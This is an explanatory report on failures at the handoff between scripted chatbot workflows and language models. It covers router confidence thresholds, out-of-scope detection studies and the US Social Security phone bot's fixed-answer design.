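# Failures where scripted workflows hand over to language models

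## Scripted workflows, language models and the points where they meet

Companies, hospitals and public agencies run automated assistants that answer people by chat or telephone. Many combine two kinds of software. A scripted flow is a fixed sequence of steps and branches that designers write in advance and a program follows to complete a task, such as changing a booking or refunding a purchase. A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that can compose a reply to almost any message. The flows handle the tasks their designers foresaw, and the model handles some or all of the rest.

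The conversation therefore has to pass between the scripted workflow and the language model, sometimes several times. Each transfer is a handoff, which can go wrong even when the workflow and the model both work as intended. For instance, a message may go to the wrong one or arrive without the facts needed to handle it.

### How a scripted assistant works

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, trace the basic design to GUS, a travel-planning program of the 1970s, and say it dominated industry for more than thirty years afterwards. When a message arrives, the program first works out the intent, which is the category of request. "Show me morning flights from Boston to San Francisco on Tuesday" has the intent "show flights". The program then extracts the slots, which are the named values the task requires. In this example, they are an origin, a destination, a day and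 a time of day. If a slot is still empty, the program asks a prewritten question to fill it, such as "What day would you like to leave?" Once it has every value, it queries a database or carries out the action, and reports the result.

The program keeps a dialogue state across messages: the current step, the values collected, the checks passed and any question awaiting an answer. It especially needs this state to interpret short messages such as "Tuesday", which means little by itself but is a complete answer to a question about the day of departure.

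An assistant with several flows also needs a router, the component that decides which flow, model or person receives a message. According to Google Cloud's documentation for Dialogflow CX, its platform for building assistants, designers give each intent at least ten to twenty example phrases, and machine learning extends the list to similar wordings. The software then scores each user message against the possible intents, from 0.0 (completely uncertain) to 1.0 (completely certain). If the highest score reaches the confidence threshold, the software selects that intent and its flow proceeds. Otherwise the message goes to the fallback, which in a purely scripted assistant is a stock reply such as "I'm sorry, I didn't understand that."

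An assistant can misread a message because it resembles an example phrase. A room-booking assistant trained on "I'd like to book a room" may also treat a request to buy a book about rooms as a booking. Designers can add that request as a negative example, but negative examples affect every intent. Google Cloud warns that if designers add "international calling" to keep messages about it out of a travel flow, they also keep those messages out of a flow about international calls.

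Setting the threshold involves a similar trade-off, because raising it sends more valid requests to the stock reply and lowering it starts more wrong flows. Some speech systems ease this trade-off with several thresholds. Jurafsky and Martin describe a scheme with three, α < β < γ. Below α, the system rejects the message. Between α and β, it asks the user to confirm what it understood. Between β and γ, it repeats what it understood while asking the next question. At γ or above, it proceeds without confirmation.

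### Why operators add models and keep scripts

Much of the reason for adding a language model is that a scripted assistant's stock reply does little to help the user. Microsoft's *Enhancing productivity with Generative AI*, a training page for the assistant-building tool Copilot Studio, describes the older practice, in which an assistant that could not determine the intent asked the user to rephrase and, after two such prompts, transferred the user to a human agent. An out-of-scope request, one that none of the flows covers, therefore led to two pointless exchanges before taking up an employee's time. A language model can answer many of these requests from the operator's own documents, without anyone writing a flow for them.

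The number of branches grows quickly if operators write more flows instead. Shi, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *FLOWAGENT*, use the example of a patient who pauses while booking a hospital appointment to ask about a medical condition, then wants to resume. Designers must add connections throughout the flow to allow for that one digression. Users can also change their minds about which hospital they want, confirm things out of order or give an unrelated answer at nearly any step.

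The reason to keep scripts is control. Google Cloud's *Generative versus deterministic* recommends flows to operators who need explicit control over replies, but says they take longer to design. It adds that even in a flow, the software uses language models to recognise the user's intention, and that this step can be non-deterministic. The operator has full control only once the software has settled the intention, so the software may start the wrong flow even though each flow is predictable from its first step onwards.

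The alternative is to write the procedure into the model's instructions and trust the model to follow it. Shi and colleagues warn that the model may tell a patient that an appointment is booked when it is not.

Public bodies have further reasons to use rules. Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* that a correct answer in a legal setting must adhere strictly to statute and procedure, so a probable approximation is not enough. Someone must also be able to audit the answer. They argue that a municipality cannot reasonably be accountable for what a chatbot tells a citizen unless it can see valid legal reasoning behind the answer. They concede that translating statutes into formal rules takes immense manual effort and that the resulting systems often break on ambiguous input.

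Software vendors have been moving towards language models, though not completely. Microsoft's *Classic vs. new agent experience* describes a new version of Copilot Studio in which written instructions replace explicit flows. Microsoft directs operators who need precise control over every step to the older version, and offers no way to move an existing assistant between the two.

### Four arrangements

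*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) distinguishes thirteen ways to combine a language model with rules, but four broad arrangements are enough to compare deployed assistants.

In the simplest arrangement, the router works as before, but a model replaces the stock reply when the script has no answer. Google Cloud's *Generative fallback* describes a feature of this kind, which operators can switch on for messages that match no intent and for answers that do not fit the slot a flow is trying to fill. The operator writes a prompt, and the software can insert the transcript, the latest message, and descriptions of the active flow and intents. Google Cloud's list of insertions does not include slot values or checks passed, so the model may have to infer these from the transcript even though the flow holds them as exact data.

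In other systems, the model interprets the user's message and the script acts on it. AWS's *Improve intent classification and slot resolution in Lex V2 with assisted NLU* describes this arrangement in Lex, Amazon's cloud service for building assistants. The model picks the intent and fills the slots, using only the intents and slots that the designers configured. Operators can have the model process every message or use it only as a fallback. As a fallback, it picks the intent when the older classifier falls below the confidence threshold or finds no match, and it fills slots when that classifier misses a value.

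Since November 2025, Amazon Lex has offered the option of making the model the main interpreter. AWS's *Amazon Lex now supports LLMs as the primary option* (2025) gives the example of a customer who needs "help with my flight". The model asks whether the customer wants to check the flight's status, upgrade or change it. Chalkidis and colleagues use the same division in a prototype that advises citizens after close contact with a Covid-19 case. A rule-based controller executes an 11-page government guideline, and the language model serves only as the conversational interface to it. The software company Rasa also builds its CALM framework on this division. Every message in such a system involves a handoff from interpretation to action, so if the model misinterprets a message, the flow will carry out the wrong request even when the flow itself works correctly.

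The model can also control the process, calling flows and other tools as required. Generative orchestration, now the default setting in the classic version of Microsoft's Copilot Studio, works this way. The model chooses flows and tools by their descriptions, may combine several, and writes its own questions to obtain missing information. Under the older setting, a tool could run only when a flow called it. Operators who give a model this much freedom often add guards, which are checks in ordinary code that must pass before an action runs, whatever the model outputs.

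Airbnb's customer-support assistant is a large example. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how one model selects structured refund and cancellation flows, a smaller model writes the reply, and backend code blocks any reference to an action not on the list for that turn. In the previous version, a single model chose the action and wrote the reply. When Zhao and colleagues ran about 1,000 identical turns through both versions, references to invented actions fell from 2.14 percent to zero.

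The same team found that guards on actions were not enough, and concluded that "the handoff is the architecture." Giving the writing model only the cited sources made the handoff shorter but lost context, such as why an action was unavailable.

Finally, the script may take over when the model fails. Google Cloud's fallback feature checks the prompt and the generated reply against a list of banned phrases. If it finds one, classifies the text as unsafe, or fails to generate a reply, the user gets a reply that designers wrote in advance. This works only if the system detects the failure, so a fluent, false answer that contains no banned phrase may well reach the user.

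An assistant can combine several of these arrangements. Google Cloud's feature, for example, uses a model as the fallback for the flow and a stock reply as the fallback for the model. The following sections include cases of all four arrangements, because each has a handoff that can fail.

### An invented example: a shop's returns flow

Suppose an online shop has one scripted flow, which handles returns. The flow collects an order number, then verifies the customer's identity by emailing a six-digit code to the address on the order and asking the customer to type it in. If the code matches and the item cost $100 or less, the flow issues a refund. It passes cases involving more expensive items to an employee. A language model with access to the shop's published policies handles everything else. The router's confidence threshold is 0.6.

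A customer writes that she wants to send back a pair of boots. The router scores this at 0.91 for the intent "return an item", so the flow starts and prompts her for the order number. She types 482137. The flow stores the number in its slot, emails her a code and prompts her to enter the code.

Instead of typing the code, she asks whether she will get the delivery fee back too. The flow cannot use this as a code, and the best intent score is only 0.35, so the router hands the conversation to the language model. The router should also pass on the dialogue state: the order number, her unverified identity status, and the unanswered request for the code. The model finds the relevant policy and replies that the shop refunds delivery fees only for faulty goods, and that she still needs to enter the code for her return.

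Her next message is "550917". By itself, this could be a code or another order number, and only the pending question shows which it is. The router sends the message to the flow at the step where she left off. The code matches, the boots cost $80, and the flow issues the refund.

| Customer's message | Part that replies | Order number | Identity | Question awaiting an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
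| Wants to return boots | Returns flow | Empty | Not verified | Order number |
| Gives the order number | Returns flow | 482137 | Not verified | Code |
| Asks about the delivery fee | Language model | 482137 | Not verified | Code |
| Types the code | Returns flow | 482137 | Verified | None |

The dialogue state is the same after the customer's second and third messages. The model's answer about delivery fees should leave the return where it was, which requires both the workflow and the model to keep track of the return, even though only the workflow is carrying it out.

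### Four ways the handoff can fail

Misrouting means sending a message to a part of the system that should not handle it. If the shop had a parcel-tracking flow, the word "delivery" in the customer's question might have pushed the score for that intent over the threshold and started tracking in the middle of her return. Conversely, a message such as "these boots fell apart in a week" may score too low to start the returns flow, leaving the customer with a sympathetic chat with the model instead of a refund.

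Lost state means that the part taking over lacks something the assistant had already established. If the model had received only the question about the delivery fee, it could not have reminded the customer about the code. If the pending question had been lost when control returned to the flow, the flow might have mistaken 550917 for a new order number.

Users can exploit the system by getting from one part what the other would refuse. A customer whose boots cost $140 cannot get an automatic refund from the flow, but any off-script remark will transfer her to the model, and she can argue there until it generates a promise of a refund. If the shop has also given the model a way to issue store credit, she may get that too.

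A guarantee stops at the handoff when it holds for only one part of the system but people rely on it for the whole. The shop can truthfully say that its returns flow never pays out before verifying identity, even if the model can issue store credit without a check. An end-to-end guarantee covers the whole system, including every handoff, so the shop could give one only if it had closed or guarded every route by which a customer can get a refund or credit.

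## Which messages a script fails to handle: a smartwatch assistant and tests of routers

How often a router makes mistakes depends on what people say to it, and operators rarely publish those messages. One exception is a set of messages to a German-language smartwatch health assistant. In *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026) studied six months of messages from 2024 and 2025 that the assistant's router could not classify. They released 3,030 of them as a dataset called VoxFallbacks.

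### What reached the fallback

The smartwatch assistant serves older and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries. It can place emergency calls, measure a pulse, log drinks, give reminders and answer general questions. Users touch the watch face to speak, and the microphone also opens automatically after some prompts, such as a reminder to drink. Microsoft software transcribes the speech, and Google's Dialogflow routes the transcript. About 6–7 percent of requests scored below the confidence threshold and went to the fallback.

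The team started with 7,857 such messages from more than 500 people, most of them aged 60 to 90. They removed duplicates, empty transcripts and replies from the middle of a dialogue, then sorted the remaining 3,030 by what the user had wanted, if anything. Three researchers independently labelled the same sample of 350 messages. Their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

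| Kind of message | Number | Share | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not addressed to the watch | 2,138 | 70.6% | Silence |
| Clear request that the assistant could have served | 731 | 24.1% | Start the right flow |
| Clear request that it does not support | 103 | 3.4% | Explain what it can do |
| Unclear, or several requests at once | 58 | 1.9% | Ask a question |

Many of the unaddressed messages were background speech. One was the end of the standard warning in German medicine advertisements, which tells viewers to ask their doctor or pharmacist. Some requests that the assistant could have served failed because they were transcribed incorrectly. For example, "Puls messen" (measure pulse) became "Pultmessen" (roughly "desk measuring"). Other users changed their minds mid-sentence, including one who mentioned an emergency and then asked for a joke.

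These shares count each distinct message once, however often it came up. When the team ran a classifier over all 7,857 original messages, the unaddressed share was even higher.

In the simplest hybrid arrangement, a language model replaces the stock reply and answers whatever the flows reject. On this watch, most of what it answered would be sound from the television, so it would need a filter in front of it.

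### Sorting the rejected messages

Schneider and colleagues built such a filter with two stages. The first checks whether the user was addressing the watch, and if not, the watch stays silent. The second assigns each remaining message to one of the assistant's 18 skills or labels it unsupported or unclear.

At each stage, they compared an embedding classifier with a small language model given a prompt describing the categories. An embedding classifier converts a message into a long list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. A simple statistical model then learns from labelled examples which lists belong to which category. The language models they tried were Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, in versions with about 4 billion parameters each, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano.

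The embedding classifiers had the highest F1 scores in both stages. F1 combines precision (the share of accepted messages that were genuine requests) with recall (the share of genuine requests accepted). In stage one the best embedding classifier scored 0.852 and the best language model, Gemma 4, scored 0.818. The classifier accepted about 803 of the 892 genuine requests and Gemma about 740, while each also accepted somewhat under 200 unaddressed messages. The classifier was also faster, at roughly 40 milliseconds against 229. Qwen did much worse when its prompt included examples. It accepted nearly every message, and its accuracy was 45 percent, far below the 71 percent a program would get by ignoring every message.

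The gap was wider in stage two, where the best classifier had an average F1 across categories of 0.810 and Gemma had 0.727. Giving the language models a shortlist of five likely skills raised Qwen's F1 but lowered the scores of the other two, perhaps because the shortlist sometimes lacked the right skill.

The classifiers most likely succeeded because of their training data. In each round of testing they learned from four-fifths of the labelled messages, about 2,400 in stage one, all from the same assistant, while the language models had a description and at most a few examples. The team also chose small language models and switched off their reasoning to keep replies fast. The result is good evidence that an operator with a few thousand labelled messages should try a small classifier first, but it is little evidence about larger models.

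Even the classifier with the highest F1 score would have ignored about one genuine request in ten, which could be dangerous on a watch that places emergency calls. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that missing an emergency is far worse than most errors, but they weight all errors equally in their scores.

### What the fallback log leaves out

VoxFallbacks contains only messages that scored below the threshold. If a message scored above it and the router started the wrong flow, the message never reached the fallback and is not in the data.

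The missing group could be large. If 7,857 fallbacks were 6–7 percent of requests, the assistant received between 112,000 and 131,000 requests, and more than 100,000 of them met the threshold. Nobody labelled those requests, and if 1 percent of them started the wrong flow, over a thousand messages would have been misrouted.

The same gap makes the 3.4 percent share for unsupported requests hard to interpret. Users may have made few such requests, since the assistant answers general questions and can write poems, or the router may have given many of them a high score for matching a flow. The team also removed replies from the middle of a dialogue, so cases of lost state cannot be identified from the dataset.

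Outside researchers can seldom supply the missing information. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) used mainly public test sets because real routing logs are confidential and generally unavailable.

### Out-of-scope requests in the CLINC150 test

In a public test set, researchers know the right answer for every message, including those the router accepts. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150, the usual test set for out-of-scope requests. Crowd workers wrote 22,500 requests covering 150 intents in ten areas such as banking, travel and cooking. It also has 1,200 out-of-scope requests in the same style, such as "how are my sports teams doing". Some of these were failed attempts to write a supported request.

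Larson and colleagues found that routers that classified supported requests very well could still miss most out-of-scope ones. BERT, a language model they trained further on the dataset, picked the right intent for 96.9 percent of supported requests but identified only 40.3 percent of out-of-scope ones. Dialogflow, the platform later used in the smartwatch, identified 26.7 percent when the researchers used a confidence threshold. The rest would have started a flow. Google has probably improved the software since 2019, but the result makes it plausible that many unsupported requests on the watch never reached the fallback.

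Adding more flows may not help. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), who built an out-of-scope detector on a small embedding model called MiniLM, note that routers easily mistake out-of-scope requests for known intents they resemble. Every method they tested scored lower on out-of-scope detection as the number of known intents rose. Part of that drop may be an artefact, because each newly known intent also removes out-of-scope examples from the test, which tends to lower F1. But Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024), in *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, used a measure that does not depend on the mix of examples and still found that language models became worse at spotting out-of-scope requests as the list of intents grew and as each intent became broader.

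*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compares a current commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on CLINC150. Claude was given the list of intents and no examples, while RoBERTa was trained on the dataset. Claude identified 85.6 percent of the out-of-scope requests and RoBERTa 58.1 percent. RoBERTa did better on supported requests, choosing the right intent 96.0 percent of the time, compared with 89.2 percent for Claude.

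The test has 4,500 supported requests and 1,000 out-of-scope ones, so the published rates imply roughly these numbers of errors:

| Error | Claude Haiku | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope request starts a flow | 144 | 419 |
| Supported request starts the wrong flow | 328 | 169 |
| Supported request goes to the fallback | 158 | 11 |
| Total | 630 | 599 |

Claude and RoBERTa make nearly the same number of errors in total. Claude sends more messages to the fallback unnecessarily, and RoBERTa starts more flows that it should not. Which model is better depends on how serious each kind of error is.

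### Why small classifiers won on the watch

Trained classifiers were better than language models at rejecting messages in the smartwatch data, but a language model was better than a trained classifier on CLINC150. The studies differ in language, noise, labelled data and the size of their language models.

Size probably accounts for some of the difference, since Claude Haiku is likely larger than the models tested on the watch data. Among the Mistral models that Arora and colleagues tested, average out-of-scope recall rose from 0.33 for the 7-billion-parameter version to 0.64 for Mistral Large. However, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 0.46, below the smaller Claude 3 Haiku at 0.60. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) tested whether models can judge if a speaker is addressing them or another person, a task closer to stage one on the watch. Models with 24 and 27 billion parameters were right on more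 than 98 percent of clear cases. The largest of the three, with 33 billion, replied to 61.9 percent of the remarks meant for someone else.

The labelled data differ much more. About 71 percent of the examples used to train the watch's stage-one classifiers were messages to reject. RoBERTa's training set had 250 out-of-scope examples among 15,250, or less than 2 percent. When Larson and colleagues had earlier raised the number of out-of-scope examples from 100 to 250, BERT's out-of-scope recall rose from 40.3 to 59.2 percent, close to RoBERTa's later result.

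Even artificial examples can help. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) made some by blending the numerical representations of requests with different intents, and added unrelated questions from another dataset. Its small classifier reached an average F1 of 95.9 percent on unknown requests in a version of CLINC150, compared with 62.3 percent for a standard method that only checks whether the classifier's top score passes a threshold. The test withholds some of the 150 intents from training, so these figures are not comparable with Claude's.

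Language models, however, seem to handle noise better than a simple classifier does. Rodrigues and Vas generated spoken versions of 120 requests, added static and transcribed the result. With static as loud as the speech, Claude was right 92.5 percent of the time and a simple word-based classifier 80.0 percent. If garbled transcripts had been the main difficulty on the watch, the language models should have had an advantage. But static over a single command is a poor substitute for a television in the same room, whose speech may be transcribed perfectly. Acoustic information could help there, because text alone does not show how near a voice is. Wagner, Churchill and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Approach to Device-Directed Speech Detection with Large Language Models*, reduced errors in detecting speech meant for a device by up to 39 percent when they added acoustic information to the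 text.

The watch messages were in German, and CLINC150 is in English. Small language models may be weaker in German, but neither study ran the same test in both languages. Labelled examples of messages to reject are the best-supported explanation, but only an experiment that varied one factor at a time could confirm it.

### Sending only uncertain messages to a language model

Labelled out-of-scope messages are scarce, and language models are slow. Rodrigues and Vas measured a typical response time of 981 milliseconds for Claude, compared with 2.4 milliseconds for RoBERTa. One compromise is to have a small classifier handle the easy messages and pass the rest to a language model.

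*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built around a classifier already used in a commercial assistant. The classifier ranks the possible intents of a message. A second program measures how well it can reconstruct the message's numerical representation from patterns in the training data, and a large error indicates uncertainty. If the error is below a set limit, the system uses the classifier's top-ranked intent. Otherwise, a language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, receives descriptions of the top three intents and either picks one or labels the message out of scope.

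The training method needs no out-of-scope data. The team took about five messages per intent and made two training examples from each. One paired the message with the classifier's candidate intents and the right label, and the other paired it with three wrong candidates and the label "out of scope".

On messages from three shopping and gaming chatbots, the system's average F1 was 0.722 when it sent few messages to the language model and 0.761 when it sent many. Sending every message to the language model gave 0.757, so the classifier did at least as well on the easy messages it handled itself. The language model needed the extra training. On 6,492 real messages from the company's own assistant, F1 fell from 0.831 to 0.748 as more messages went to a Llama model without it.

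Zaera and colleagues also measured the group that the smartwatch data doesn't show. On the chatbot of a fitness-supplement shop, between 40 and 88 percent of the supported requests that the classifier got wrong went on to the language model, depending on the limit on calls to the model. Under the strictest limit, the classifier's confidence was too high for the other 60 percent to be passed on. Raising the share that reaches the model reduces the savings, but the team preferred a setting that sends many messages to it.

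Arora and colleagues ran a classifier up to twenty times per message with random parts switched off, and consulted a language model if the answers varied. Where test messages resembled the training data, the combined system came within about two percentage points of Claude 3 Haiku's F1 and cut the average response time from 2.3 to 1.3 seconds. On questions from a shopping forum that the classifier had not been trained for, the system's F1 was 0.485, compared with 0.619 for Claude alone. Presumably the classifier often gave the same wrong answer on every run, so the system did not consult the language model.

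### Deriving the confidence threshold

All these systems need a cut-off, and its best value depends on the costs of the possible errors. Let *p* be the probability that the router's first choice is right. Suppose that running the right flow costs nothing, running a wrong flow costs *W*, and using the fallback costs *F*, with *F* smaller than *W*. If the router runs the flow, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. If it uses the fallback, the cost is *F*. Running the flow is cheaper when

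(1 − *p*)*W* < *F*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *F*/*W*.

This is a form of Chow's rule, which dates from 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a rejection is penalized 0.2 times as much as an error, so the threshold is 0.8. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule for any number of categories.

The invented shop's threshold of 0.6 would be right if a fallback cost $1 and a wrong flow cost $2.50. For a message with a score of 0.70, running the flow would have an expected cost of 0.30 × $2.50 = $0.75, which is less than $1, so the router should run it. If a wrong flow cost $10, the threshold would rise to 0.9. Running the flow at 0.70 would then cost $3 on average, so the router should use the $1 fallback.

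The same costs can determine which router to use. In the CLINC150 test, Claude starts about 472 wrong flows and uses the fallback about 1,014 times, including the times when it should. RoBERTa starts about 588 wrong flows and uses the fallback about 592 times. Claude is therefore cheaper if 116*W* exceeds 422*F*, which happens when a wrong flow costs more than about 3.6 times as much as a fallback. This comparison leaves out the price of the model and assumes that 18 percent of requests are out of scope, as in the test.

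A single threshold is rarely right for a whole assistant, because mistakes do more harm in some flows than in others. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026), which describes a system that answers questions about Islam, warns that if the router sends an inheritance question to a component that generates free text, the answer may break the arithmetic or legal rules that fix each heir's share.

The cost of a fallback can also depend on what the user wanted. On the smartwatch, a stock reply to a half-heard question about the weather is a nuisance, while the same reply to a call for help could be a disaster. Let *M* be the cost of using the fallback when the user did want the flow. The expected cost of the fallback becomes *pM* + (1 − *p*)*F*, and the router should run the flow when

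*p* > (*W* − *F*) / (*W* − *F* + *M*).

If *M* equals *F*, this reduces to the earlier rule. Suppose the penalties are 20 for a false emergency call, 1 for an ordinary fallback and 1,000 for a missed emergency. The watch would need a confidence of 0.95 to place the call under the simple rule, but less than 0.02 under the corrected one. Such a low threshold would set off calls whenever a television drama mentioned an ambulance, so designers would do better to have the watch ask the user to confirm.

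### When the score is misleading

The rule requires *p* to be a real probability. A keyword trigger, like those in the eating-disorder chatbot Tessa, does not supply one. Most classifiers output a number between 0 and 1, but that number is a probability only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 80 percent of the time when its score is around 0.8. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) cautions against Chow's rule when scores are only estimates from data, as they always are in a deployed assistant.

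*When to Call an LLM* (2026) observes, in a study of emotion recognition, that a poorly calibrated classifier wastes calls to the language model on answers that were already right if its confidence scores are too low. If the scores are too high, wrong answers stand unnoticed.

Confidence scores can be far too high. *Act2Intention* (2026) tested software that predicts what a phone user wants to do next, and kept only predictions with confidence above 0.80. Only 44 percent of those were right. If a fallback costs $1 and a wrong flow costs $5, the rule sets the threshold at 0.80. If a router's scores were this inaccurate, each flow it ran would cost an average of 0.56 × $5 = $2.80, nearly three times as much as the fallback.

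The scores in that experiment were still useful for ranking, since accuracy without any threshold was only 31 percent. *READY or Not* (2026) points out that a threshold works with any score that ranks riskier cases lower, even if the score is not a probability. In that case, though, the operator cannot calculate the threshold from costs alone. Someone has to label a sample of messages, including ones the router accepted, and find the threshold with the lowest cost.

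Cheng, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Intent Routing for Conversational AI via Signed Lexical Evidence*, show how to choose a threshold that meets a target error rate. For each candidate threshold, they count the errors among accepted messages in a labelled sample, then calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. They choose the threshold that accepts the most messages while keeping that limit at or below the target. A strict target requires a lot of data. To establish an error rate of at most 2 percent, their method needs at least 343 accepted messages, even if none of them is an error.

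With a target error rate of 5 percent, their router accepted 89.6 percent of requests in a banking test and got 2.65 percent of those wrong. It accepted nearly all the supported requests in CLINC150, with an average error of 4.94 percent. The method's guarantee applies only while new messages resemble the labelled sample. When Cheng and colleagues swapped two neighbouring letters in one word of each CLINC150 request, the router still accepted 98.9 percent, and its error rate rose to 19.35 percent. Such errors also limit what an operator can guarantee about the whole assistant, even if each flow is reliable.

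Out-of-scope requests cause a different problem. A typical classifier divides its confidence among the intents it has, so its score assumes that one of them is right. For an out-of-scope request, none is right, however high the score. If *p* is the probability that the flow is right for in-scope messages with a given score, and a share *q* of all messages with that score are out of scope, the overall probability is (1 − *q*)*p*. In the case where a wrong flow costs $10 and the threshold is 0.9, a score of 0.95 is high enough to run the flow. But if one in ten messages with that score is out of scope, the probability that the flow is right is only 0.855, and the fallback would be cheaper.

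Cheng and colleagues also tested this, with a mixture in which 10 percent of requests were out of scope. The error rate on CLINC150 rose to 14.11 percent, which implies that the router accepted nearly all the out-of-scope requests. Its threshold had been set using only supported requests, for which accepting almost everything was good enough.

### Letting a model choose the fallback

Operators can avoid thresholds by adding a fallback option, such as "other", that a language model can choose. *Lost in the Fallback* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models of about 4 billion parameters that return one option from a list. Each request listed fifteen named categories and a fallback. Each message appeared twice, once with its category among the named options and once with that category covered by the fallback instead.

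In a separate test, the model Intern-Decision had correctly classified 329 of 500 questions. On those 329, it chose correctly 97.9 percent of the time when the right category was a named option, but only 23.1 percent of the time when the right answer was the fallback, "other". The model could recognise a question's category and still pick a wrong named option instead of "other".

These figures come from a version in which the instructions defined the fallback as everything outside the named categories. Intern-Decision did considerably better when the instructions instead listed the categories that the fallback covered, although the two definitions are logically equivalent. For another model, JevK5, which wording worked better depended on the fallback's position in the list. Even when it was given the correct category, JevK5 selected the fallback in only 14.8 percent of the cases that required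 it under the first wording and 71.1 percent under the second, though it chose every named option correctly. An operator might change the fallback's position or rephrase its definition without retesting the router.

The best of the four models, Kev, still handled 64 to 81 percent of messages correctly in all four combinations of category and wording, depending on the dataset. Xie and colleagues partly fixed the problem by moving the decision back into the script. Intern-Decision named the category from the full list, and ordinary code then looked up whether that category had its own option or belonged to the fallback. The share of questions handled correctly in both presentations rose from 21.0 to 65.8 percent. Mistakes in naming the category still sent 22.8 percent of questions to the fallback when a named option was right.

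## The US Social Security phone bot: fixed answers to open questions

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays retirement, disability and survivor benefits to more than 70 million people. Since April 2025, a bot has answered calls to its national 800 number. The bot opens with "How can I help you today?", according to *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, an article from AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans. Callers can therefore ask anything, but the bot answers only from a list of 74 frequently asked questions, according to *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) from the SSA Office of the Inspector General, the agency's independent auditor.

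The phone line also has automated services for set tasks, such as checking a claim or ordering a replacement Medicare card. During business hours, callers can speak to an employee instead. If the estimated wait is more than five minutes, they can ask for a callback.

### What the AI does

A language model could interpret the caller's question, write the answer, or do both. In 2025, agency spokesman Stephen McGraw said the AI "simply matches the words the customer speaks with frequently asked questions" and does not generate the final response, according to Government Executive's *Senate Democrats want more information on SSA's use of AI*.

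It is unclear whether a language model does the matching. A small classifier like the ones Schneider and colleagues tested on smartwatch messages could also do it. Neither McGraw's statement nor the audit identifies the method, gives a confidence threshold, or explains what the bot does when nothing matches.

AARP describes the bot as generative AI that "learns as it goes", which conflicts with McGraw's account for the agency. The agency's account is more convincing because the replies AARP recorded read like prewritten text. For example, when a tester asked how to estimate a benefit, the bot also said that people can apply for retirement at most four months ahead, which the tester hadn't asked about. A legal-aid lawyer told AARP that the bot had improved since its launch. That may well be true, but employees could have improved it by revising the answers. The SSA Office of the Inspector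 General found that the agency had used its new phone platform to improve the frequently asked questions.

If McGraw is right, the bot cannot invent a benefit rule, but it can still give an outdated answer or the answer to a different question. It also has no useful answer for a caller whose question is not on the list.

### A caller who could not get out

KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* describes a call that John McGing, a former SSA employee, made on behalf of his son. He wanted to know how to prevent overpayments, which the government might later reclaim. McGing said that the bot gave canned answers to generic questions no matter what he told it, and that pressing keys did nothing. Eventually the bot "glitched or whatever", and he reached an employee.

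This is one man's account, but others describe similar problems. A client of the legal-aid lawyer asked whether the agency had processed a request to reconsider an overpayment, and the bot replied with information about railroad pensions and domestic partnerships. Four senators, in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2025), cited a recording of a caller who repeatedly asked for a live agent and did not get one. They had also received reports of the bot hanging up before answering callers' questions.

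A router that must choose one of its listed answers would produce what McGing heard. Suppose it compares his question with the 74 on its list, and the best match is "How do I report a change in income?", with a score of 0.34. With no minimum score, the router plays the answer to that question. When he rephrases, another irrelevant question may score slightly higher, so he hears a different answer that is no more useful. With a minimum of 0.6, neither answer would play and the call would go to the fallback.

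A threshold is useful only if the fallback moves callers closer to an answer. AARP's tester asked "How do I estimate my Social Security benefit?" twice in a row. The bot first recommended the agency's website in general terms and asked again how it could help. Only its second reply mentioned estimates. The first may have been a stock reply for questions the router could not match. If so, the bot has a "none of these" outcome, but it leaves callers to repeat the question it has just failed to answer. Someone like McGing would find it hard to tell this from having no fallback.

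The usual way to get past the bot is to say "agent". The software has to recognise that word too, and McGraw acknowledged that background noise and poor connections can affect the bot. A key press would be a good backup because it needs no speech recognition, but McGing's key presses did nothing. One plausible explanation for how he eventually got past the bot is that the phone system transfers a call when the bot crashes. The software can detect a crash, but it treats an irrelevant answer as a normal reply.

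Microsoft's older practice of transferring a user after two failed attempts might not have helped McGing, because a router that always finds a match never registers a failure. The bot would have to ask whether its answer had helped, and transfer callers who said no. Designers can also test how a bot handles questions before launch. The British government's trial phone bot, described in the Cabinet Office's *AI Contact Centre*, comes with a test of more than 30 questions that shows which it answers, refuses and refers elsewhere.

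The agency does use a language model to answer open questions from its own employees. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the agency's chief AI officer said at a conference in June 2026 that frontline employees use a chatbot that searches policy documents and links to the relevant policy. An employee can check the linked policy before advising a caller like McGing, but a caller could not easily check a generated answer heard over the phone.

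### What "handled by automation" counts

Automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025. The SSA Office of the Inspector General cited this increase as an example of the bot reducing the burden on employees.

The bot cannot account for all of it. Half of fiscal 2025 had passed before the bot launched, and the figure includes the automated services for set tasks. Until April 2025 the agency also counted responses instead of calls, so a caller who asked about a replacement card and then about an office location was counted twice. The auditors confirmed that the reported figures were accurate from May onwards, but did not check those for fiscal 2024. According to AARP, automation handled 1.6 million calls in September 2025, little more than half the monthly average for the year.

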